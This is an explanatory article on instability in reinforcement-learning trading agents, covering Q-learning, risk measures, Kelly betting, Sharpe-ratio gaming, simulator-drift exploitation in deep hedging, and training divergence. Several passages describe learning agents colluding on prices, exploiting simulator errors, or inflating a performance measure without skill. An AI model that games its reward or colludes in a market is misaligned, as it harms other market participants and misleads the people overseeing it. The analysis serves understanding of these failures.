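# Reinforcement learning without constraints as a source of instability in autonomous trading agents

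## How a trading agent learns, and what it means to leave it unconstrained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. When the actions are trades, the reward is usually profit, or profit minus some other quantity. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, reviewed 167 articles from 2017 to 2025 that apply the method to portfolio management, algorithmic trading and market making (standing ready to buy and sell at quoted prices).

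An agent that learns only from profit can make bets that empty its account. Its behaviour can break down when the market changes. It can also make money by manipulating prices, which harms others in the market. These failures are all called instability, but fixing one may not help with another.

### One agent, from observation to update

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with simple learning agents that act as informed speculators. At the start of each trading period, an agent observes its state, which consists of the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. The agent then chooses an action, which is one of fifteen order sizes. A market maker sets the price based on the total flow of orders, including those from traders who buy and sell at random. The agent's reward is the asset's value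 minus the price, multiplied by the number of units ordered. For example, buying five units at 101 when the asset is worth 102 earns a reward of 5.

The rule that turns a state into an action is the agent's policy, and learning means improving it. The usual objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in period $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that chance might bring, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Dou and colleagues use 0.95, so a reward twenty periods away counts for about 36 per cent of its face value, and a steady reward of 1 per period for ever is worth 20 today. The sum over time matters because today's order affects the price, and the price is part of the state in which the agent trades tomorrow. Mathematicians call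 this arrangement of states, actions, rewards and chance a Markov decision process, "Markov" meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

The agent starts with no knowledge of how the market maker sets prices or what the other traders do. Q-learning, the method in these simulations, gets round this with a table. The table has one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for every pairing of a state $s$ with an action $a$, and the entry estimates the discounted rewards that will follow if the agent takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. With 31 price levels, ten levels each for the present and previous value, and fifteen order sizes, that comes to 46,500 entries. After each trade the agent corrects one of them:

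$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows the trade, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new experience relative to the old estimate. Suppose the table's entry for buying five units in the current state is 50. The agent buys and earns 5, as above, and the highest entry for the next state is 60. The value implied by the new experience is 5 + 0.95 × 60 = 62. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Dou and colleagues chose, the entry becomes 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 62 = 50.12. At a price of 104, the same trade would have lost 10, the implied value would have been 47, and the entry would have fallen to 49.97.

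Each trade changes an entry in the table only slightly, so over many trades the entry comes to reflect an average. Suppose one order always earns 1, and another earns 101 half the time and loses 99 the other half. If both lead to the same later states, their entries will hover around the same number, and the table won't show that the second order is riskier.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out whether the others were better, so it has to explore. In these simulations the agent places a random order with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, where $\beta$ is 0.0000005. Every order is random at first, but the share of random orders falls to half after about 1.4 million periods and to 1% after about 9.2 million. Nobody could afford this much random trading in a live market because, as Hoque and colleagues point out, a bad experiment loses real money. Developers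 therefore do most of the training on past prices or in simulators, and some switch learning off afterwards. In the system that *PPO-HRAP* (2026) describes, rewards change the policy during training, but once the agent is in use the software only logs them, so the agent trades by a fixed policy that it learned rather than one a human wrote.

Tables work only for small problems. For larger ones, agents replace the table with a neural network or adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise expected reward. Direct adjustment suits an agent that must choose portfolio weights on a continuous scale. With either method, the agent still repeats the same loop of observing, acting, collecting a reward and updating.

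### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

Software that does not learn has traded for decades. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein distinguishes these older algorithms, which carry out the instructions of the people who deploy them, from learning agents, which arrive at strategies those people would not have envisioned. Engineers can read a fixed rule before they switch it on, but they mostly have to test a learned policy to find out what it will do.

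A price forecaster is trained for accuracy and holds no position. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, observed that a simulation of the market becomes a trading agent only once it also takes in its own risk and profit and loss. A good forecast doesn't determine how much to bet on it, and most of the danger comes from the size of the bet.

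The newest systems related to reinforcement-learning traders are language models with brokerage accounts. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, announced that customers could connect AI agents to a separate account and let them place orders without input on each one. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would get a version they can instruct in plain English, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Interactive Brokers followed in October with a service that Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, described in similar terms. In these products the customer's instructions define the task, as the reward does for a reinforcement-learning trader. A language model can still lose the customer's money, but arguments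 about what profit maximisation does to a policy apply to it only to the extent that somebody has trained or told it to maximise profit.

Some systems combine language models with reinforcement learning. In *GIFT* (2026), a language model proposes what a trading agent should observe and how it should be rewarded, and a separate reinforcement-learning policy then learns to trade.

### Measuring risk on ten months of returns

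Judging whether an agent takes too much risk requires a way to measure risk. The table below follows an invented account that starts at 100. The last column shows the same trades with leverage of 3, meaning that the position is three times the trader's own capital. The trader borrows the other two thirds of the position at a safe rate of 0.2 per cent a month and resets the leverage to 3 every month.

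| Month | Return | Account | Account with leverage of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3% | 103.0 | 108.6 |
| 2 | +4% | 107.1 | 121.2 |
| 3 | −2% | 105.0 | 113.4 |
| 4 | +5% | 110.2 | 130.0 |
| 5 | +2% | 112.4 | 137.3 |
| 6 | −4% | 107.9 | 120.3 |
| 7 | −10% | 97.1 | 83.7 |
| 8 | +6% | 103.0 | 98.4 |
| 9 | +1% | 104.0 | 101.0 |
| 10 | +5% | 109.2 | 115.7 |

Drawdown is the fall of an account from its highest value so far. The first account peaks at 112.4 and drops to 97.1, a drawdown of 13.6 per cent, which is larger than the loss in any single month because two bad months came in a row. The leveraged account ends higher but has a drawdown of 39 per cent. At leverage of 10, the loss in month seven alone would have wiped it out.

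Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that the account exceeds only with a stated small probability. In two of these ten months the unleveraged account lost more than 2 per cent, so its monthly VaR at the 20 per cent level is 2 per cent. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst share of cases. Here the worst fifth is the two months with losses of 10 and 4 per cent, so CVaR is 7 per cent. If month seven had brought a loss of 40 per cent instead of 10, VaR would still be 2 per cent, but CVaR would rise to 22, so people who worry about rare disasters tend to prefer CVaR.

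The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of returns. With an average return of 1 per cent a month, a safe rate of 0.2 per cent and a standard deviation of about 5 per cent, the ratio is (1 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.16. The leveraged account has the same ratio, because leverage multiplies both parts of the fraction by the same factor. A single bad month can therefore ruin a trader who has a respectable Sharpe ratio.

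### What "unconstrained" means, and where a limit can sit

An unconstrained trading agent can be defined as one trained on profit alone, with no limit on risk built into its reward or training, or applied to its orders. Hall's warning about an "unconstrained profit maximising function" fits this kind of agent. The agent still faces other limits, as all traders do, because budgets are finite and a broker that lends against a position requires the trader to put up some capital, known as margin.

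A budget alone does little to limit the risks a trading agent takes. On Robinhood, an agent can access only the money that the customer deposits in a separate account. This protects the customer's other savings, but Robinhood warns that the agent can still lose everything in the account. Subtracting fees from the reward doesn't limit risk either, because it only measures profit correctly. Some technical papers use "unconstrained" more narrowly. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), it describes an agent whose training problem contains no constraint. Such an agent could still be subject to strict controls when it trades.

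The reward is the earliest place to set a limit. *PPO-HRAP* starts from the portfolio's return and subtracts penalties for a deepening drawdown, for straying from an allocation that suits current conditions, and for reshuffling the portfolio too much. The drawdown penalty grows when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares, rises. Adding terms like these is called reward shaping. Because the penalties are only subtracted from the return, a large enough expected profit can still outweigh them.

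A designer can instead keep the reward unchanged and add constraints to the training problem. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises reward while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* puts such a limit on CVaR. In its tests on simulated robots, the constrained agent moved more cautiously than the unconstrained one. This shows that the method can work, but a market's behaviour changes from year to year, unlike a robot's physics.

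A safety layer can alter or block an order before it goes out. The one in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts the portfolio's next value from a deliberately pessimistic estimate of returns. If the proposed order would use up the permitted drawdown too quickly, the layer replaces it with one that would not. Cruder versions are common. Roberts mentions that Robinhood's customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time or require their approval for each transaction.

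The last place to put a constraint is outside the agent, in the firm or the market. A firm can have a kill switch, which cancels its orders and stops the algorithm, and an exchange can have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move. Limits in the reward or the training problem change what the agent learns, whereas these outside controls can stop the damage without making the policy any less risky, provided they act in time.

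### Three kinds of instability

Instability in a trading account means ruinous losses. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares portfolio agents that differ only in a setting for their attitude to risk. On data outside the training sample, every risk-averse agent made money and kept its gross exposure (the sum of its long and short positions) between about 110 and 186 per cent of capital. Every risk-neutral or risk-seeking agent built up heavy leverage and suffered catastrophic losses. The study's remedy was to change the objective, because the risk-neutral agents were doing what their objective rewarded.

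Learning instability is a fault in the policy itself, which behaves erratically or stops working. *GIFT* notes that short-term profit is a noisy training signal in a market whose patterns keep changing, and training can easily reward luck as if it were skill. Hall distinguishes model failure, where a model does not do what was specified, from misspecification, where the specification itself turns out to be a mistake. Learning instability is mostly model failure. If an agent correctly maximises expected profit and goes bust, the problem is misspecification, and better training would not have prevented it.

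Market instability means that prices move away from value or become more volatile. An agent that manipulates prices successfully can cause this while its account grows and its drawdown stays small, so the measures in the previous section, which look only at the trader's own returns, would not reveal it. Remedies for the other two failures can also fail to prevent it. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, agents that collude trade less aggressively than competing agents would, so a cap on order size would not stop them. Financial instability is a separate problem, and Hall treats market instability as one possible cause of it.

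### What kinds of evidence there are

Theorists can prove what a given objective favours under stated assumptions. They have difficulty when many learning agents interact because, as Goldstein explains, economists have not established notions of equilibrium for such agents as they have for rational humans. Backtests, which run a policy on past prices, are good for finding ruinous bets and policies that stop working. But past prices do not react to the agent's orders, so a backtest cannot show how the agent would have affected the market.

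Simulated markets do react. Goldstein considers their results credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. The agents may well behave the same way in both settings, but the simulated market is still a simplification, and in these experiments the way agents come to collude depends on how much random trading the researchers include. The agents of Dou and colleagues also have no account balance to run down, so their behaviour is no guide to account instability.

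Deployed systems and incident reports involve real money and prices, but researchers have no data on which market players use which algorithms. Hoque and colleagues note that firms keep their strategies and results private. Supervisors can ask firms about their methods, but the answers do not establish how those methods affected prices.

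## Theory: what maximising profit alone tells an agent to do

Suppose an agent starts with 100 in its account and can bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each round it can stake any part of its account on heads, and it either doubles the stake or loses it. How much should the agent stake?

An agent rewarded only for profit should stake its whole account in every round. A stake of $b$ earns $b$ with probability 0.6 and loses $b$ with probability 0.4, so the expected profit is $0.6b - 0.4b = 0.2b$, which rises with the stake. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, Ferguson extends the argument to many rounds by working backwards. In the last round the agent should stake everything, which turns an account of $W$ into $1.2W$ on average. Each unit carried forward from the round before is therefore worth 1.2 on average, however large the account is, so staking everything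 also maximises the expected final account in that round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

After 20 rounds the expected account is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, times the starting amount. But the agent has only a $0.6^{20}$ chance, about 0.004 per cent, of winning every round and holding roughly 105 million. If it loses even one round, it has nothing. Kelly (1956) pointed out in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* that a gambler who bets this way indefinitely goes broke with probability one.

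Discounting later rewards doesn't help. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues used, the expected profit from each round is still worth 14 per cent more than that from the round before, because 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. A designer also can't count on the agent failing to find the all-in policy. An agent that judged policies only by how whole games ended might miss it, since only about one all-in game in 27,000 ends with any money. But Q-learning updates its estimates after every round, so it can learn the advantage of a larger stake from single wins and losses.

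### Where the average comes from

The table compares fixed stakes over 100 rounds. The middle column averages over every possible sequence of wins and losses, and the last column gives the account after the typical 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake each round | Average account | Account after 60 wins, 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 724 | 450 |
| 20% | 5,050 | 749 |
| 30% | 33,930 | 437 |
| 40% | 220,000 | 78 |
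| 50% | 1.38 million | 3 |
| 100% | 8.28 billion | 0 |

With a stake of 50 per cent, the average account grows by 10 per cent a round while the typical account shrinks by 3.3 per cent. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain the gap. They prove that, over a long horizon, someone who maximises expected wealth ranks each action $a$ by

$$\max_{q}\,\left[\,r(a,q) - I(q)\,\right]$$

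where $q$ is the share of rounds won, $r(a,q)$ is the account's growth rate at that share, and $I(q)$ measures how quickly the share becomes improbable as the rounds go on. The maximum picks out the one kind of history that supplies nearly all of the average. For the coin and a stake of 50 per cent, that history has 82 per cent wins. The chance of winning at least 82 rounds out of 100 is about two in a million, yet histories of this kind supply most of the 1.38 million in the table.

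The same logic can make an agent bet without any advantage. Ferguson considers a gambler who doesn't know the odds and thinks every win probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the first bet has an expected profit of zero. If there are two rounds, though, staking the whole account of 100 on the first gives an expected 133 at the end, whereas watching the first round and then deciding whether to bet on the second gives 117. A win in the first round raises the estimated probability to two thirds, and a gambler who staked everything now has 200 rather than 100 to bet at those better odds. Ferguson notes that with more rounds, maximising expected profit may even require staking everything on an unfavourable bet.

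### Leverage, costs and reinvestment

All of this follows mathematically from the rules of the game, which cap the stake at 100 per cent because the agent can't bet more than it has. In trading, the agent may be able to borrow and bet more. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* gives the rule for maximising the mean account: bet it all, and use leverage if possible. Expected profit of $0.2b$ keeps rising with $b$, so the stake that maximises it is the largest the broker allows. At leverage of 2, one lost round leaves the agent owing as much as it started with.

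A cost proportional to the stake changes little. At a cost of 5 per 100 staked, expected profit falls to $0.15b$ and the agent still stakes everything. It would stop betting only if the cost exceeded 20 per 100. The cost of market impact, however, usually grows faster than the order. If a stake of $b$ costs $0.0001b^2$, expected profit in a single round is $0.2b - 0.0001b^2$, which peaks at a stake of 1,000. An account of 500 is still staked in full, but an account of 100,000 stakes only 1 per cent. The incentive to bet everything is therefore strongest for small accounts in markets that can easily absorb their orders.

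Ruin also requires the agent to reinvest. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and concluded that this gambler should maximise expected profit. According to *The Kelly Criterion*, a player with $100 who bets $1 on each of 300 rounds with the 60/40 coin expects to win $60 and is unlikely to go bust. Profits from fixed stakes add up instead of multiplying, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A firm that fixes the size of every trade and regularly withdraws the profits avoids this cause of ruin, although its agent can still lose money on bad trades.

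### A logarithmic reward and its limits

A designer who wants the agent to reinvest can prevent all-in bets without adding a constraint, by making each round's reward the logarithm of the account's growth. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the final account divided by the starting one. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no possible gain makes up for any chance of losing everything. For the 60/40 coin and a stake of a fraction $f$ of the account, the expected reward is

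$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

This peaks at $f = 0.2$, where a typical account grows by about 2 per cent a round. For even-money bets with win probability $p$, the growth-maximising stake is $2p-1$, known as the Kelly stake. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39 per cent, and beyond that the account shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable. Ferguson proves that an agent maximising the expected logarithm of its account one round ahead also maximises it over the whole game, even if the odds change and the agent learns about them as it plays. The proof assumes that the agent's bets don't affect later odds, an assumption that market impact would violate.

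So an explicit constraint isn't always necessary, but a logarithmic reward guards only against losses that the agent considers possible. If the agent knew only the ten monthly returns tabulated in the previous section, the leverage with the highest average logarithmic reward would be almost exactly 3, as in the table's last column. At that leverage, a monthly fall of one third would wipe out the account, but none of the ten months had one, so the reward doesn't discourage the position. Ziemba (2016) notes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that a Kelly bettor can go bankrupt only by using leverage.

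An agent that avoids bankruptcy can still lose almost all its money. Ziemba describes a simulation of 700 bets in a row, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake, repeated 1,000 times from a starting account of 1,000. Kelly stakes produced a median final account of 17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the starting money. The worst run ended with 18, a loss of 98 per cent, even without leverage. Halving every stake raised the worst result to 145 and the number of runs that ended ahead from 870 to 954, but lowered the median to 8,043.

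The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades objecting to the idea that everyone should maximise growth. In his 1979 paper *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though Years* (Samuelson, 2011), he conceded that in a long enough game the growth maximiser will almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but denied that this was a reason to change his tastes. Someone who values money by its square root should stake 38 per cent on the 60/40 coin, at which typical growth is close to zero. Someone who values an account of $w$ at $-1/w$, and so cares more about losses, should stake 10 per cent. Neither stake moves towards the Kelly stake of 20 per cent as the number of rounds increases, so a long horizon doesn't make the Kelly stake right for these people.

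Defenders of the rule reply that maximising growth is more than a personal preference. Ziemba quotes Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, who thought it fair to say that one portfolio does better than another "in the long run" if it is certain to move ahead eventually and stay ahead. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* interprets the expected logarithm as the growth rate of one account over time, whereas expected wealth is an average over many parallel accounts. That is a good argument against maximising expected wealth in a single account, but it doesn't answer Samuelson, because an investor who knows how fast each account will probably grow may still prefer a slower one with smaller losses. Kelly accepted that, if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

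Both sides of that debate assume that the agent knows the odds. An agent that believes the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time will stake 40 per cent of its account, which will typically shrink slowly. If it underestimates the chance at 55 per cent, it stakes 10 per cent and still achieves three quarters of the maximum growth. Overestimating an advantage is therefore much more costly than underestimating it by a similar amount, which is a practical reason to stake less than the formula gives, regardless of Samuelson's argument.

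### Exploiting errors in a model of the market

Agents that search for profit tend to overestimate their advantage. Suppose an agent tests ten worthless trading rules on 100 past even-money bets each. On average, the luckiest rule will have won about 58 times. If the agent treats 58 per cent as that rule's true chance of winning, it maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth by staking 16 per cent of its account on each bet. The true chance is still 50 per cent, so over the next 100 bets a typical account loses nearly three quarters of its value. Any search for the most profitable policy favours policies that look more profitable in the data or the simulator than they really are.

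In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in agents with a different job, which was to hedge unusual options sold by a bank. Hedging means making trades whose gains offset what the bank may have to pay. The researchers, from JP Morgan and Imperial College London, trained neural networks to do this in a simulated market. Simulators that learn from past prices also learn their drift, the average direction in which prices moved. The S&P 500 had risen over the ten years before the paper, so buying shares and selling puts looked like a winning strategy. A put pays its owner if the market falls below a set level, so the seller collects a premium and bears the loss in a crash.

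They show that the trained policy does two jobs at once:

$$a^*_{\mathbb{P}} = a^*_{\mathbb{Q}} + a^*_0$$

The left side is the best policy in the original simulator. The first term on the right is a true hedge for the option. The second is the policy the agent would follow if it had nothing to hedge, which is purely a bet on the simulator's drift. The split is exact when trading is free and the agent maximises exponential utility, a reward that weights losses more heavily than equal gains.

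In an invented example, a put sells for 2.00 but pays out an average of 1.50 in a simulator that produces too few crashes. Selling it therefore appears to earn 0.50. If the true average payout is 2.10, each sale loses 0.10 on average. The larger the apparent profit, the more puts the agent will sell. Trading costs can prevent this, since an agent that had to pay 0.60 per put would see no profit in selling.

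To remove the drift, Buehler and colleagues first train an agent with nothing to hedge, so that all its trades are bets on the simulator's errors or trends. They then reweight the simulated price paths, giving less weight to those on which this agent made money and more to those on which it lost. After the reweighting, no policy can expect a profit once it has paid trading costs. This requires each instrument's average value to fall between the prices at which the agent could sell and buy it, but not to match its price exactly. A second agent then learns to hedge on the reweighted paths.

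They tried this on a digital call, an option that pays a fixed sum if the price ends above a set level. In the original simulator, the ordinary hedge had a wider spread of profits and losses than the clean hedge, which was trained on reweighted paths. Subtracting the bet on drift made the two similar. When the researchers then made fairly small changes to the probabilities of the simulated paths, the ordinary hedge's results became much worse, but the clean hedge's hardly changed. They had chosen changes that would hurt the ordinary hedge, and both hedges traded only in simulation, so the experiment shows the weakness but does not measure how much money it would lose in practice. The method removes real trends as well as false ones, so it suits a hedger but not an agent whose job is to profit from trends.

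These agents were risk-averse, so penalising losses doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a faulty simulator. Risk aversion ordinarily limits the size of a bet, but not if the simulator contains an arbitrage, a strategy that sometimes makes money and never loses any. Buehler and colleagues prove that no finite position is then best, because every increase in size looks like an improvement. One pricing error could be enough to create such an arbitrage. Zhang (2025) warns in *Tail-Safe Hedging* that hedging agents trained on average performance can look competitive and still suffer catastrophic losses, and that simulators with too few sudden jumps make this worse.

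### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

If profit ignores risk, why not reward the Sharpe ratio instead? One difficulty is that the ratio measures risk by the standard deviation, which treats one enormous loss very differently from the way an account does. Compare two invented strategies, with returns measured above the safe rate:

| | Steady trader | Insurance seller |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly returns | +6% or −4%, equally likely | +1% in 99 months of 100, −30% in the other |
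| Average | 1.00% | 0.69% |
| Standard deviation | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Worst month | −4% | −30% |

The insurance seller earns less and can lose far more in a month, yet has the higher ratio. It would probably look even better in a backtest, because there is a 55 per cent chance that 60 months pass without a crash, and the measured standard deviation is then zero and the ratio has no upper limit. Leverage leaves the ratio unchanged, so an agent rewarded on it has no reason to avoid leverage of 3.5, at which one bad month would wipe out its account. A limit on value at risk can fail to prevent the same loss if it excludes events this rare.

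Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, calculated how far a manager with no skill could raise the Sharpe ratio by selling options. They consider an index with an expected return of 15 per cent a year, a volatility of 15 per cent and a safe rate of 5 per cent. Holding the index gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. The manager can also sell calls, which means giving up gains above a set price, and puts, which means taking extra losses below a set price. Selling the best mixture of one kind of call and one kind of put raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts that start to pay out when the index has fallen by 12 per cent. The payoff formula implies that a fall of about 37 per cent in the index would leave this portfolio with nothing, while an investor holding only the index would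 still have 63 per cent of their money.

The formula for the maximum Sharpe ratio has been proved for a market in which the manager can trade options on every outcome. The shape of the best portfolio depends on the distribution of returns. If returns are lognormal, the standard assumption in option pricing, the best portfolio has limited gains and a long tail of losses. Under the log-Laplace distribution, which Goetzmann and colleagues also tried, it cuts off both extreme gains and extreme losses. An agent that maximises the Sharpe ratio will therefore not always sell crash insurance, but it has a strong incentive to do so in the most commonly used model.

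The Sharpe ratio also penalises unusually high returns. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who could always tell which half of the firms in an industry would do better over the coming year. Combining their forecasts across industries gave a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the size of the gains varied from year to year. An agent with such a record could raise its Sharpe ratio by giving up its best returns.

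The incentive also changes during the evaluation period. If the average return above the safe rate has been negative so far, the manager does best to take as much leverage as possible, because large later returns will outweigh the early losses in the final calculation. After an unusually good start, the manager should aim for lower returns than before. Neither change depends on the market's prospects. An agent rewarded on its Sharpe ratio would have the same incentive if designers calculated the ratio over a fixed period and let the agent see its results so far.

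High Sharpe ratios have misled human investors. Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. According to press reports, its strategy included selling puts on American share indices. It told investors that it could lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30 per cent. One investor, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million. A backtest that contained no crash would have rewarded a learning agent for the same strategy.

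Some measures resist this kind of gaming. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, find that managers can substantially inflate popular measures even when trading costs are high. They also identify conditions under which a manipulation-proof measure exists, and it resembles the average of a power utility function over past returns. The square root and $-1/w$ from the discussion of Samuelson are both power utility functions, and the logarithm is a limiting case. The reward's designer still has to choose the power, which determines how much growth the agent will give up for safety.

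## Theory and measurement: why learning itself is unstable on market data

Training can fail to produce a good policy even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants, and market data make several kinds of failure more likely.

### How estimates can grow without limit

Real market data have far too many states for the tables that Dou and colleagues used. *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to trade cryptocurrency futures by observing about 300 indicators calculated from recent prices and orders. These agents use neural networks, in which all states share the same parameters, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

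*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a minimal example of the trouble this can cause. It has two states. The first always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Neither gives any reward, so both have a value of zero. The discount factor is 0.99.

Suppose the agent stores one number, $w$, and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. If $w$ starts at 10, the estimates are 10 and 20. An update on the first state moves its estimate towards 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and with a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 10.98. But this also raises the second state's estimate, to 21.96, so the next update has a higher target. Each update increases $w$ by 9.8 per cent, and after 100 updates $w$ is about 115,000.

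Each update on the second state reduces $w$ by only 0.4 per cent. An agent that learned from its own path would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second, so $w$ would shrink to zero, its correct value. But if more than about 4 per cent of the updates come from the first state, $w$ grows without limit.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call the cause of this the deadly triad. It combines function approximation (both states share one $w$), bootstrapping (the agent updates an estimate towards another estimate) and off-policy data (the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is evaluating). Removing any one of them stops the divergence in this example. A table would store a separate value for each state, using the actual rewards would make the target zero, and data from the agent's own policy would consist almost entirely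 of the second state. Removing one is less certain to work in larger problems, and *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions a case in which on-policy training also diverged.

A Q-learning trader that trains a neural network on old trades has all three parts of the triad. Engineers often calculate the update targets from a copy of the network that changes only occasionally, so that the targets do not change with every update. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that combines such a copy with a cap on the estimates. This version is provably stable for linear approximations such as $w$ and $2w$, but the proof does not cover neural networks. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) removed bootstrapping, which made training more robust, but some instability remained because a neural network could not accurately represent the true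 values.

Many trading studies instead use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, learns from the policy's own recent actions and limits the size of each update. The triad is less likely to destabilise PPO, so PPO's erratic results on market data need another explanation.

### Why worthless trades can look valuable

Even when Q-learning does not diverge, it tends to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose an agent can place five orders in some state, each with a true value of zero. After a few noisy trades, it estimates their values at −4, −1, 0, +2 and +3. These errors average zero, but Q-learning values the state at the highest estimate, +3. With a discount factor of 0.95, an order that earns nothing and leads to this state now appears to be worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and an order one step earlier appears to be worth 2.71, so the agent would give up a certain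 profit of 2 to reach this state.

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so averaging over many such states does not remove the bias. With fifteen orders and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.7 on average. If fresh errors of this size kept appearing in every state, bootstrapping would accumulate them until worthless orders appeared to be worth about 33.

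More data help, but slowly. For a simple problem with $k$ actions and reward noise $\sigma$, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the overestimate after $n$ episodes is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k\log k}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so halving this lower bound takes four times as many episodes. An agent can replay ten years of prices a thousand times, but this does not produce a thousand independent decades.

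Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the best order and the other to value it. In the example, the first set would pick the order that looks worth +3, but a second set learned from different trades would value that order at zero on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the usual neural-network version only partially solves the problem. Both sets also learn from the same market history, so if a misleading pattern runs through that history, it is likely to cause the same error in both.

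### What markets add

The signal in market data is weak. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about sixteen years of returns before its average return is two standard errors above the risk-free rate. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained 100 PPO agents to pick fifteen of 103 Taiwanese shares to hold each day. Over 345 test days, the agents' rankings of the shares had an average correlation of 0.0043 with daily returns. Chance produces errors of about 0.0054, so this result is not evidence that the agents ranked shares better than at random. The shares they held beat the average share by 0.015 per cent a day, but trading cost the typical agent 0.028 per cent a day.

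*The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Mertens, 2025) describes a similar problem in trading euros against dollars. Every trade costs money, so an agent that has learned little does best by never changing its position, and several of his agents did that. By the time an agent has learned enough to trade, it is close to fitting noise. None of his configurations was reliably profitable on new data.

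Even a large market data set contains few crises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) used 105,680 daily records of twenty large American companies from 2000 to 2020. But shares tend to fall together, so the training years up to 2018 contain only two major crashes, after the dot-com boom and in 2008.

Designers can invent more crises, but this can destabilise training. Bendatu and Lu (2026), in *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, explain that when a crash is invented for a day that was actually calm, the historical data don't show what would have followed it. If the agent receives the reward from the invented crash but then moves to the calm day that actually came next, its estimates combine a reward and a next state from different scenarios. They fixed this by constructing a matching next state for each invented crash. In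 tests on 31 sets of American shares and funds, this reduced the maximum drawdown by up to 53 per cent compared with other methods.

Exploration also reduces returns. Lin and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple rule that buys recent winners, then ran eight of them over the training years, with learning switched off, both with and without the random noise that PPO adds for exploration. The noise hardly changed which shares the networks held on average, but it more than doubled their turnover because shares near the cutoff kept moving in and out of the portfolio. The scores imply that the typical account would have ended the six years about 47 per cent smaller with the noise than without it. An agent trained in simulation therefore has to learn from rewards much worse than its policy would earn without the noise, although it loses no real money.

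When Lin and colleagues trained these eight networks further with PPO, the networks' median return in the later test period fell from 387 to 142 per cent. The score that PPO was supposed to maximise also fell, from +0.89 to −8.40 on the training data. Buying fifteen random shares once and holding them typically scored +0.92. The learning itself was unstable, because the policy got worse even by the measure it was trained to improve.

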